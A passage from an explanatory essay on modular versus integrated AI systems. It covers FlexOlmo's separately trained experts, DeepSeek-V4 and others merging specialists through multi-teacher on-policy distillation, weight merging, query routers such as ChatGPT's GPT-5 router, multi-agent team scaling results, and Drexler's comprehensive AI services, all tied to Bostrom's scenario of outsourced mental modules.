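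*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for this joint training. It is designed to let organizations with private data, such as hospitals, contribute to a model without sharing their records. Each contributor starts from the same 7-billion-parameter public model, adds an expert to every layer, and trains the new experts on private data while the public model's own feed-forward part and attention layers stay frozen. Because the new experts learn to work alongside the frozen public part, they can later work alongside experts that other contributors trained the same way.

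Each contributor also trains one row of the router. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the contributor's documents, so the router scores that contributor's expert highly on similar text. Engineers combine the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their rows, and can remove an expert by deleting its row. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

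The table gives their results for a version with public text and three special data sets: mathematics, code and educational writing. The average covers eight groups of tests.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Experts joined without learning to coordinate | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
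| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, equal computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, equal data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The joined model kept all of the mathematics specialist's ability but lost about a fifth of the code specialist's score. It slightly beat a mixture of experts trained jointly with the same amount of computation but only half the data. With all the data and twice the computation, joint training scored almost 4 points higher. Training experts separately therefore lowers performance, but the loss is moderate for an organization that can't share its data anyway. Shi and colleagues also tested a form of Branch-Train-MiX whose final training used only public data. It averaged 40.0, but that isn't a fair measure of the original method, which needs data from every field at that stage.

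FlexOlmo is the closest case here to Bostrom's market in modules, since different owners can build experts separately and a user can add or remove them. But the experts fit together only because everyone uses the same frozen base. Without training to make them work together, their average score was less than 2 points above the public model's. An expert made for one base would probably be useless in another, because the two bases would represent text with different internal numbers. Improving the base could therefore force every contributor to retrain. A market of this kind would need a standard that rarely changes, but base models improve within months.

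FlexOlmo's experts are also large and take a lot of computation to run. A version with eight experts has 37 billion parameters in total, with about 4.3 billion in each expert, more than half the size of the original public model. It uses four experts for each token, so it activates 20 billion parameters, compared with the public model's 7 billion.

Experts from a single training run can sometimes also be updated separately. Wang, Bhagia and Min removed a quarter of EMO's experts, fine-tuned them on their own and put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the fine-tuned part alone. They describe this as a preliminary test.

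### Whether the design concedes the case for specialization

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that tasks in a single network compete for capacity and can have conflicting gradients. They describe models that route queries to specialized sets of parameters as "a technological acknowledgment of this limitation". If they are right, even the most successful generalist models would be evidence for specialists.

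Their argument fits the 1991 paper, whose method was meant to prevent interference, but it fits later models less well. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Switch Transformer as their example, but its developers mainly wanted more capacity for the same computation. The experts in standard models don't divide the work by task in any simple way, and Wang, Bhagia and Min's standard model performed much worse when restricted to one subject's experts.

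Performance results give the argument some support, though. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a dense model and a standard mixture of experts on the same 130 billion tokens, with both using about 1 billion parameters per token. The mixture of experts scored 37.5 percent on a broad set of exam questions, and the dense model scored 33.0 percent. Using different parameters for different tokens clearly helps when computation per token is fixed. But the mixture of experts also had about 14 times as many parameters in total, so its advantage may come from greater capacity and not from dividing the work. A fairer test of Goldfeder and colleagues' claim would include a dense model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the same text. If the mixture of experts also beat that model, dividing the work would seem valuable in itself, not just as a way to save computation.

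Even then, the experts would be far from separate minds. An expert processes one token at a time and couldn't read a sentence on its own, because only the attention layers move information between tokens. Herbst, Wermter and Lee explain that every layer adds its output to the same running state, so later layers receive what each expert contributes. In a standard model, the experts, the router and the attention layers also learn together in one training run. The result is still an integrated system, even if 97 percent of its parameters are inactive for any given token.

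This weakens the argument about resources in the outsourcing scenario, because V4-Pro keeps its unused parts but skips most of the computation they would require. It still has to store them, so a user with little memory still has a good reason to take only a piece of a model like EMO.

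## DeepSeek-V4 and similar models: specialists trained apart, then merged

DeepSeek trained the experts inside DeepSeek-V4 together in one run. But in post-training, it trained more than ten complete specialist models separately, then taught a single student model what each of them could do. Several other developers used a similar method in 2026. The specialists exist only to train a generalist, which is almost the reverse of companies distilling small models from large ones.

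### The see-saw effect

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the problem that led to this method. Improving one skill in post-training often makes others worse, which the report calls the "see-saw" effect. Larger translation networks mostly escaped such interference, but all their language pairs had the same kind of loss. In reinforcement learning, each skill tends to have its own reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and run tests on code, while a letter needs a judge with a list of criteria.

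*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model that a company runs for its own staff. When the developers trained the model on several rewards at once, it consistently got worse at following the exact constraints in a request as it improved on the other rewards.

Training the skills one after another has its own problems. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at Xiaomi on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model had 98 percent of a specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57 percent in mathematics, and its mathematics scores fell during the software engineering training.

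### How DeepSeek merges its specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. DeepSeek first fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its domain, then applied reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties. The merging step entirely replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on mixed domains that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

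That step is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student generates answers to questions from every domain, and the specialist in each domain processes the answers that belong to it, such as programs for the coding specialist. At each position in an answer, the specialist computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's.

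"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself, whereas in ordinary distillation it usually imitates the teacher's text. If the student drops a minus sign in the third line of a solution, and the teacher never makes that mistake, the teacher's own solutions won't show how to recover from it. A teacher that reads the student's attempt can correct what comes next. The student also gets much more detailed feedback, because on-policy distillation gives feedback on each token of a 5,000-token solution, while ordinary reinforcement learning only marks the whole solution right or wrong.

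The training program minimizes a weighted sum:

loss = Σ w_i × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The weight w_i reflects how important engineers consider specialist i. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the specialist's, and the sum runs over all tokens.

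Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and only two tokens could follow, "56" and "54". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the mathematics specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

The large term comes from "54", because the student assigns it four times as much probability as the specialist. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. Suppose the student's divergence from the coding specialist is 0.05 on a programming question. With weights of 0.7 for mathematics and 0.3 for coding, the total loss is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.23.

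Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it is weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the specialist's. The direction matters when there are several good answers. Suppose a specialist gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two ways of starting a proof, and the student chooses the first way 99 percent of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.64, while the forward one, weighted by the specialist's probabilities, is 1.61. The reverse form gives a fairly small penalty to a student that has learned only one good method, but a heavy penalty to one that produces text the specialist would be unlikely to write.

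Many developers simplify the calculation by looking only at the token the student wrote. In the multiplication example, the student would get a signal of +0.41 for writing "56" and −1.39 for writing "54". These signals average to the correct value over many attempts, but they vary a lot from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

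The method spread quickly. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes merging twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) applies the method with four teachers to a 0.3-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a user's device.

### Six specialists at Kuaishou

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report one of the most detailed tests, done mainly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They started from a general model with 35 billion parameters that the company had trained further, and made six specialists from it, one each for instruction following, perception of images and video, business tasks for agents, business understanding, general reasoning, and reasoning about the company's own field. The starting model averaged 70.10 points across the six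 skills, while the specialists, each tested only on its own skill, averaged 73.67.

The team then tried to combine all six improvements in one model of the same size. The last column shows how much of the specialists' gain each method recovered.

| Model | Average score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
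| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full new recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| The six specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The whole gain is less than 4 points, so the new recipe beats the best earlier method by only about 0.6 points. Kuaishou also hasn't published its tests for four of the six skills. But the team got a similar result in a public setting, where a 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 and its five specialists averaged 71.0. The recipe recovered 97.5 percent of that much larger gain, compared with 94.1 percent for the best earlier method.

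The recipe changes several details of the basic method, and removing any one of the main changes makes the merged model recover much less of the gain. The full recipe recovered 91.3 percent before refinement, a short final stage. Starting from the original model instead of an average of all the models' parameters reduced this to 71.4 percent. Using random practice questions, instead of ones that a specialist could answer and the starting model couldn't, reduced it to 77.4 percent. Using the forward KL divergence reduced it to 44.6 percent.

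Another change concerns how much influence each specialist has. General reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and perception answers 1,100. If every token counts equally, the reasoning specialist gets five times as much influence per question only because its subject needs longer answers. This weighting reduced recovery to 60.7 percent. Agent tasks got the largest share of the training signal and still ended up worse than in the starting model, so a large share doesn't guarantee that a skill improves.

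*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports a related imbalance. Feedback on instruction following varied several times as widely as feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's updates. The student ended up no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Turning down the instruction-following feedback helped. The see-saw can therefore return during merging, even if the specialists were trained separately.

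### Why merging gets harder as specialists drift apart

The cheapest way to combine specialists is weight merging, which needs no further training. Engineers take the change that each specialist made to the shared starting parameters, multiply it by some factor, and add all the changes together:

merged = start + Σ c_i × (specialist i − start)

The factor c_i sets how much of specialist i's change to keep. In a plain average of the Kuaishou starting model and its six specialists, every c_i is one seventh. TIES, the best merging method in the table, also throws away small changes and settles conflicts where one specialist raised a parameter and another lowered it.

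Averaging works well only if the models' parameters are close together. Suppose a tiny network computes a × b, and the right output is 4. One specialist has a = 4 and b = 1, and another has a = 1 and b = 4. Both give 4, but their average, a = b = 2.5, gives 6.25. If the specialists had stayed near a = b = 2, at 2.1 × 1.905 and 1.905 × 2.1, their average would give 4.01. Each parameter's best value depends on the others, so a large change that works in one model may not work when combined with the changes made in another.

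Liang and colleagues found something similar when they moved the starting model's parameters gradually toward each specialist's. Business understanding improved most early on, so even a small share of that specialist's change was useful, and plain averaging recovered 74 percent of its gain. General reasoning and agent tasks improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were close to the specialist's. These skills hadn't appeared at one seventh of the distance, and the averaged model did worse on both than the starting model.

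Distance also makes distillation harder. The team compared the student's 32 most probable tokens with each specialist's at every point in the student's text. The starting model shared 85.5 percent of these with the perception specialist but only 68.8 percent with the general reasoning specialist. When the overlap is low, the teacher mostly assigns low probability to the student's likely tokens, and the student rarely generates the ones the teacher prefers. Averaging the parameters first raised the overlap with the reasoning specialist to 75.3 percent, which probably explains why a merged model is a good starting point for distillation even when it performs poorly as a final model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses the same order, merging the weights of five vision-language specialists and then distilling the specialists into the merged model.

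How far specialists drift from their starting point depends on their training. Liang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on one domain tends to keep a model close to where it started, and most public studies use specialists trained this way. Their own specialists first went through large-scale fine-tuning, which moved them further from the starting point.

### Teachers of the same and of different origin

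If specialists have to stay close to the student, a stronger teacher built from a different model may work less well than a weaker one built from the student's starting model. Ma and colleagues tested this with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all built from that starting model. They replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, a stronger general model almost eight times as large, and left everything else unchanged. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the student's performance before merging and 1 is the performance of its own specialists.

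| Mathematics teacher | Feedback on the written token only | Feedback on the teacher's 64 likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist made from the student's starting model | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.600 | −1.190 |

The stronger outside teacher made the student worse at mathematics than it had been before merging. With feedback on 64 tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and the student's score on a school mathematics contest fell from 45 percent to less than 1. Its scores in software engineering, where the teacher was still a related model, held up. At the start, the student's divergence from the outside teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from its own specialist. Ma and colleagues tested only one outside teacher and kept settings that suited the original one, so more careful training might have prevented the collapse.

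*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, Apple and Duke University, 2026) varied the size of the teachers instead. The student had 1.7 billion parameters, and the specialists that taught it had either 1.7 billion or 8 billion. With same-size teachers, on-policy distillation recovered about 97 percent of the specialists' gains, both on a mixture of skills and on three agent tasks. With the larger teachers, it recovered 77 percent on the mixture and 73 percent on the agent tasks. But the larger teachers had gained more over the student, so the lower percentages don't necessarily mean that the student scored lower.

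Plain fine-tuning on the teachers' written answers worked much better with the larger teachers, recovering 93 percent on the mixture and 99 percent on the agent tasks. But after learning the agent tasks this way, the student lost an average of 14.8 points on tests outside them, compared with 3.3 points after on-policy distillation. Training on written answers can transfer a skill between very different models, as it did from DeepSeek-R1 to its much smaller students, but the student has to change more to learn this way.

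These results bear on Bostrom's condition that modules may have to fit one another. Nobody tailored DeepSeek's mathematics specialist to its coding specialist, and Xiaomi's teams could work without consulting each other. The specialists could still be combined into one student because they started from the same model, so they shared an architecture and vocabulary and behaved similarly. Within one company, this compatibility takes almost no extra effort. In a market, sellers would all have to depend on one shared base model, as FlexOlmo's contributors do.

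This restriction on merging modules into one mind doesn't apply to hiring them, though. An upload in the outsourcing scenario could still rent an unrelated module and exchange messages with it, but it probably couldn't absorb the module's skill as easily.

### Better learning or better deployment

One possible reading of this practice is that specialization is the better way to learn. On this reading, a company trains specialists separately because a network that concentrates on mathematics becomes better at it, and merges them only for convenience.

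The evidence for this is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) directly compares joint and separate reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Training five specialists and distilling them into one model took about 17,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while joint training took about 10,050. On nine tests, the distilled model averaged 61.6 points and the joint model 61.2. The joint model beat the mathematics specialist on the 2024 AIME contest, by 81.2 to 77.7 percent. Training on one skill mostly improved the others, and the mathematics specialist did better on science questions than the science specialist.

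Three other comparisons show how much the result depends on the specialists. The figures are the share of the specialists' gain that each method recovered, which each study calculates slightly differently. The last column covers an 8-billion-parameter model on the mixture of skills.

| Method | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight merging | 86% | 42% | 99% |
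| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 82% | 11% | 98% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 88% | – | 102% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 94% | 30% | 98% |

Xie and colleagues trained their specialists with reinforcement learning alone, and every method of combining them worked about equally well. On-policy distillation used almost 15 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' answers. The methods differed most in the Kuaishou experiment, where the specialists had drifted furthest.

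However, the 11 percent for fine-tuning in that experiment is probably too low, because Liang and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate, the size of each training step. Xie and colleagues found that the best learning rate for fine-tuning is about five times the best rate for on-policy distillation. When they chose the rate separately for each method and kept only the specialists' successful answers, one published gap of 5.5 points shrank to about half a point.

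Joint training therefore looks like a serious alternative, at least for small models with three to five skills. It may do worse for a company with a dozen domains and agent tasks that run for hours. But if separate training were a much better way to learn, these experiments should have shown some of that advantage.

Ma and colleagues give reasons that have more to do with running a laboratory. Separate teams can work at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings. If a run in one domain fails, only that team has to start again, whereas a failed joint run would set everyone back to the start. These are good reasons to divide the work of building a mind, and they would apply to uploads' designers too, but they don't show that a narrow mind works better once built.

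The other reading, that developers prefer to deploy a single model, has more support. Companies keep using the small specialists they distill from large models because those take less computation to run. The specialists here are as large as the merged model, so using one saves no computation. Keeping all six Kuaishou specialists would take six times the storage, and the system would have to choose among them for each request, for an average gain of a tenth of a point. DeepSeek's main model also does side jobs, such as deciding whether to search the web, that chatbots commonly give to a small helper model.

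A single model should also do better when a request needs several skills at once, such as a business report that depends on a difficult calculation. The Kuaishou comparison doesn't test this, because it scores each skill separately. But Xiaomi's merged model beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests, so combining skills doesn't always make a model slightly worse at each one.

The merged model can also be a better starting point for the next specialists. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their merged student. These raised the specialists' overall score from 1 to 1.03, and merging them back raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. If developers repeat this cycle, each new specialist will start with the skills of the earlier ones and then be merged into the next generalist. In Bostrom's scenario, one mind also splits into many parts,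 but nothing merges them again.

### What merging still loses

An average recovery close to 100 percent can hide a poor result for one skill. Xiaomi's search specialist raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 42.5 to 51.7, but the merged model reached only 45.4. In creative writing, no specialist did better than the starting model, which scored 90.1, and merging lowered the score to 86.2. In the public experiment by Liang and colleagues, the merged model kept only about 70 percent of the medical specialist's gain, although it did better than the tool-use specialist at tool use.

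The see-saw also returned at the end of the Kuaishou recipe. General reasoning still lagged after the main merging stage, so the team merged the reasoning specialist in again and trained briefly. Reasoning rose by about 2 points, a good trade for losses of slightly less than 1 point each in business understanding and reasoning about the company's field.

Skills that no specialist covers are at particular risk, because the student has no teacher for them. In the models Xie and colleagues tested, skills outside the specialists' fields fell by an average of 2.5 points with on-policy distillation and 3.6 with fine-tuning, compared with 1.1 with joint training. Liang and colleagues try to prevent this by using a frozen copy of the averaged starting model as an extra teacher, which keeps the student from moving too far from that model. Without it, recovery of the specialists' own skills fell from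 91.3 to 60.8 percent.

The merged model also loses the main convenience of modules, which is that they are easy to remove. Engineers can delete a single expert from FlexOlmo, but distilling a medical specialist into a single student changes parameters throughout the student, so they can't remove the specialist as cleanly.

It is also unclear how many specialists one model can absorb. Kuaishou has extended its recipe to dozens, and Liang and colleagues say that at that scale, training long enough for the slowest skills becomes costly. A company with enough skills to merge might find it cheaper to keep the rarest ones in separate models and use those models only when needed.

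## Routers and teams of agents: dividing work between models

A company that keeps some skills in separate models needs a way to decide which model handles each request. It can use a router to choose one model, or have several work on it together as a team of agents. Among common practices in machine learning, these two come closest to hiring a module, because each model is complete in itself and developers can replace it.

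### How a router saves money

Suppose a strong model costs 1 cent per query and a cheap one costs 0.1 cent. If a router sends 70 percent of queries to the cheap model, the average cost is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 cents, which is 63 percent less than sending every query to the strong model. Sending an easy query to the strong model wastes 0.9 cents, but sending a hard one to the cheap model may produce a wrong answer, which can cost far more.

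A router has to estimate a query's difficulty before any model has tried it. A one-line question about number theory may be much harder than a request to correct the spelling in a long letter. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, from a company that makes routing software, compared two routers that chose among three Gemini models at different prices. One router used fixed rules to score each query's complexity, and the other used the query's meaning. Both cut costs by about 58 percent, but the rule-based router got 71 of 90 questions with exact answers right, while the meaning-based router got 82. The rule-based router did not do significantly better than a control that cost the same but assigned queries at random.

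Routers can also learn from examples. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, built one called Switchcraft for agents that call other software. They trained a small language model on five sets of such calls to pick the cheapest model that would make each call correctly. Software calls suit this method because a program can often check whether a call was correct.

### What became of OpenAI's GPT-5 router

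The most prominent trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on data about when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and which answers were correct. Both models were generalists, so the router sorted questions by difficulty rather than subject.

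According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose a mode. In December 2025 it stopped automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives more weight to people's expectation that better software is faster. Both explanations are plausible, since each switch had sent a free user's question to a slower, more expensive model.

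Automatic switching continued elsewhere for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that the Instant mode could still pass complex requests to the Thinking mode. By late October 2026, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, handled every level from Instant to Extra High for eligible paying users, who set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a separate model only for the most demanding level, Pro, and a cheaper one for free users. Business customers could still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically. OpenAI had planned from the start to combine the fast and reasoning models, and it has now done so for most paid use.

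### The banking experiment

Routing can still save a lot of money in a narrower setting. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark, with three budget settings tested on held-out tasks. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model, because the same prompt can make different models fail in different ways. In one configuration, he also routed difficult situations to a larger model. The 93 percent saving implied by the title therefore can't be credited to routing alone.

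The costs cover running the models but not the developer's time. Like the cost of building a specialist, the cost of that time is recovered only over many tasks. Nambiar's method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but a bank may not learn about a mistaken transfer until the customer complains.

### Which tasks gain from a team

A router gives each query to one model. In a team of agents, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same task and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, extended in 2026), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

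In the simplest team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their results without checking them. In another, a coordinator assigned subtasks to the agents and checked their results. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and a fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The table compares the success rates of two of these teams with a single agent's, in relative terms.

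| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, the coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Debate worked best for web research (+9.2 percent) and office work (+5.6 percent). All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent at fixing software and crafting items. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent. The software and command-line results are less certain because each configuration ran on only 20 tasks.

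Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings.

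Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This is their most robust statistical result, and it suggests that better models will make teams less useful on any given task. But teams don't always help when a single agent's success rate is low. Single agents did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line work, but adding a coordinator greatly improved performance on the first and worsened it on the second.

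### What communication costs

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent agents took 11.4 turns in total, debating agents 26.1, a team with a coordinator 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Each system had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, an average of 667 per turn for the single agent but only 108 for the hybrid team. The hybrid team therefore spent much of its budget exchanging messages and had little left for working on the problem.

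The team fitted a formula for the number of turns, T, with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of three agents takes about 24 turns and a team of six about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning. Their test of larger teams is less clear-cut, since Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

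They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the change in the rate of failed tasks, which rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in a November study of agents that build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again. A team of eight may still use more tokens in total than a smaller team. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens and eight need 40,000 each (invented figures), the larger team uses fewer tokens per agent but 320,000 in total.

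### Copies with different instructions

In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents in a team shared the same base model and differed in their role prompts. The "filings researcher" and the "news analyst" therefore had the same abilities, and neither was a specialist. The results measure what is lost by dividing a task, but they can't show how much a team would gain if one member really knew more about company filings.

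The study also included 13 mixed teams on web research, but these combined stronger and weaker general models. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model, while those that used debate scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. Strong agents on the subtasks generally mattered more than a strong coordinator. An upload that hired out its work would have reason to care more about the quality of its modules than about its own skill as a manager, although the evidence for this is weak because the models differed only in general ability.

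### DeepSeek's Quick Instruction

Before a chatbot answers, it may need to decide whether to search the web, write the search queries, or judge how authoritative the sources should be. NVIDIA's researchers would consider such short, repetitive jobs ideal for a small specialist model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the large model does them itself, using a method DeepSeek calls Quick Instruction.

For every token in a conversation, each attention layer of a language model computes numbers called keys and values. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to get information from them. The server stores these numbers in a KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. A separate small model can't use this cache, because its parameters would produce different keys and values, so it has to process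 the conversation from the beginning.

With Quick Instruction, DeepSeek adds a special token for each job to the end of the conversation. The large model processes only this token, reuses the stored keys and values, and outputs its decision. It can do several jobs at once.

Suppose the conversation is 20,000 tokens long and the small model has 1 billion parameters. At about 2 operations per parameter for each token, the small model needs 40 trillion operations to read the conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so processing the special token and a one-word answer takes about 0.2 trillion. The large model therefore needs about 200 times less computation, and the small one would need less only for conversations shorter than about 100 tokens.

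This estimate leaves out the work of consulting the cache, which grows with the conversation. The small model could also keep its own cache and read only the new messages, which would reduce the large model's advantage but use more memory. DeepSeek reports that its method significantly shortens the wait for an answer and removes the need to maintain a second model.

### The price of the context

Giving a module the information it needs can account for most of the cost of using it. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, explains that an agent sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results at every step. He cites one company's data in which this input accounts for about 85 percent of a typical session's cost. Mane still divides his work among three tiers of models, but he recommends asking which model needs to see each step.

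Suppose a strong model has already read 50,000 tokens and now has to write a 200-token answer. With invented but plausible prices, the costs are:

| | Strong model, text already stored | Small model, full text | Small model, 2,000-token brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of reading, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Price of writing, per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Cost of reading | $0.0100 | $0.0150 | $0.0006 |
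| Cost of writing | $0.0020 | $0.0002 | $0.0002 |
| Total | $0.0120 | $0.0152 | $0.0008 |

The small model's output costs a tenth as much as the strong model's, but the small model costs more overall if it has to read everything. With a short brief, it is 15 times cheaper than the strong model. But if the strong model has to write that brief, the 2,000 tokens cost $0.02, which is more than the strong model would cost to do the whole job. Using the small model makes sense when the brief already exists, as with an invoice that needs sorting.

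The modules in Bostrom's scenario differ greatly in how much information they need. An arithmetic module needs only a few numbers, while an executive module needs a large part of what the upload knows, updated with every change. Arithmetic would therefore be easy to outsource even if executive work never was.

Some companies will accept the extra reading because they want to be able to replace any model. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* argues that a business must be ready to lose any model it depends on, for example through a security incident or a political dispute. It recommends keeping context and memory independent of any one family of models. Ordinary text is independent in this way, but a KV cache usually isn't, so a replacement model has to read the text again.

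Context might become easier to pass on. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could share their internal numbers directly instead of writing messages to each other. Queen already does something like this with Leela's internal numbers, but a buyer who replaced Leela with another chess engine would probably have to train a new connection.

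## What the record implies for long-run selection: the arguments

If models could share context easily, a collection of separate services could do much of what a single mind does. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop roughly this way. His forecast and the replies to it date from 2019, before large language models were in wide use, so readers can compare them with what happened next.

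### Drexler's services and their critics

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called comprehensive AI services. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. If no existing service could do a job, a service for developing other services would build one that could. The collection would then have general intelligence even if no single service did.

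These services could still have broad knowledge. A good translation service would benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be translation. Drexler doubted that anyone would gain much by training a single system to do everything. Researchers had trouble getting systems to transfer what they learned even between similar games, so he saw little reason to train one system on conversation, driving and AI research together. He preferred components that many systems could share. A driving system trained only on roads may not predict that a child will run after a ball, because this rarely happens on roads, but a component that models human behavior could learn it from playgrounds.

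He was right that broad knowledge would improve translation. But general models now use the same parameters to hold conversations, write code and prove theorems, which is much more integration than he expected.

*How Lumpy AI Services?*, an essay by Robin Hanson, quotes three critics of the forecast. One of them, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, thought the lesson of deep learning was that end-to-end training beats a structured design wherever such training is possible. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once toward the final result, instead of building it from parts with assigned jobs. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured systems need less computation, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

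In Olympiad mathematics and contest programming, general models replaced systems with hand-built machinery within about a year, much as Shah predicted. But his argument is about integration rather than breadth. Leela's network and Google's hurricane model also learned from end-to-end training, and each does only one job. Shah's argument counts against building a translator from separate grammar and vocabulary modules, but it doesn't imply that the translator should also learn unrelated tasks such as chess.

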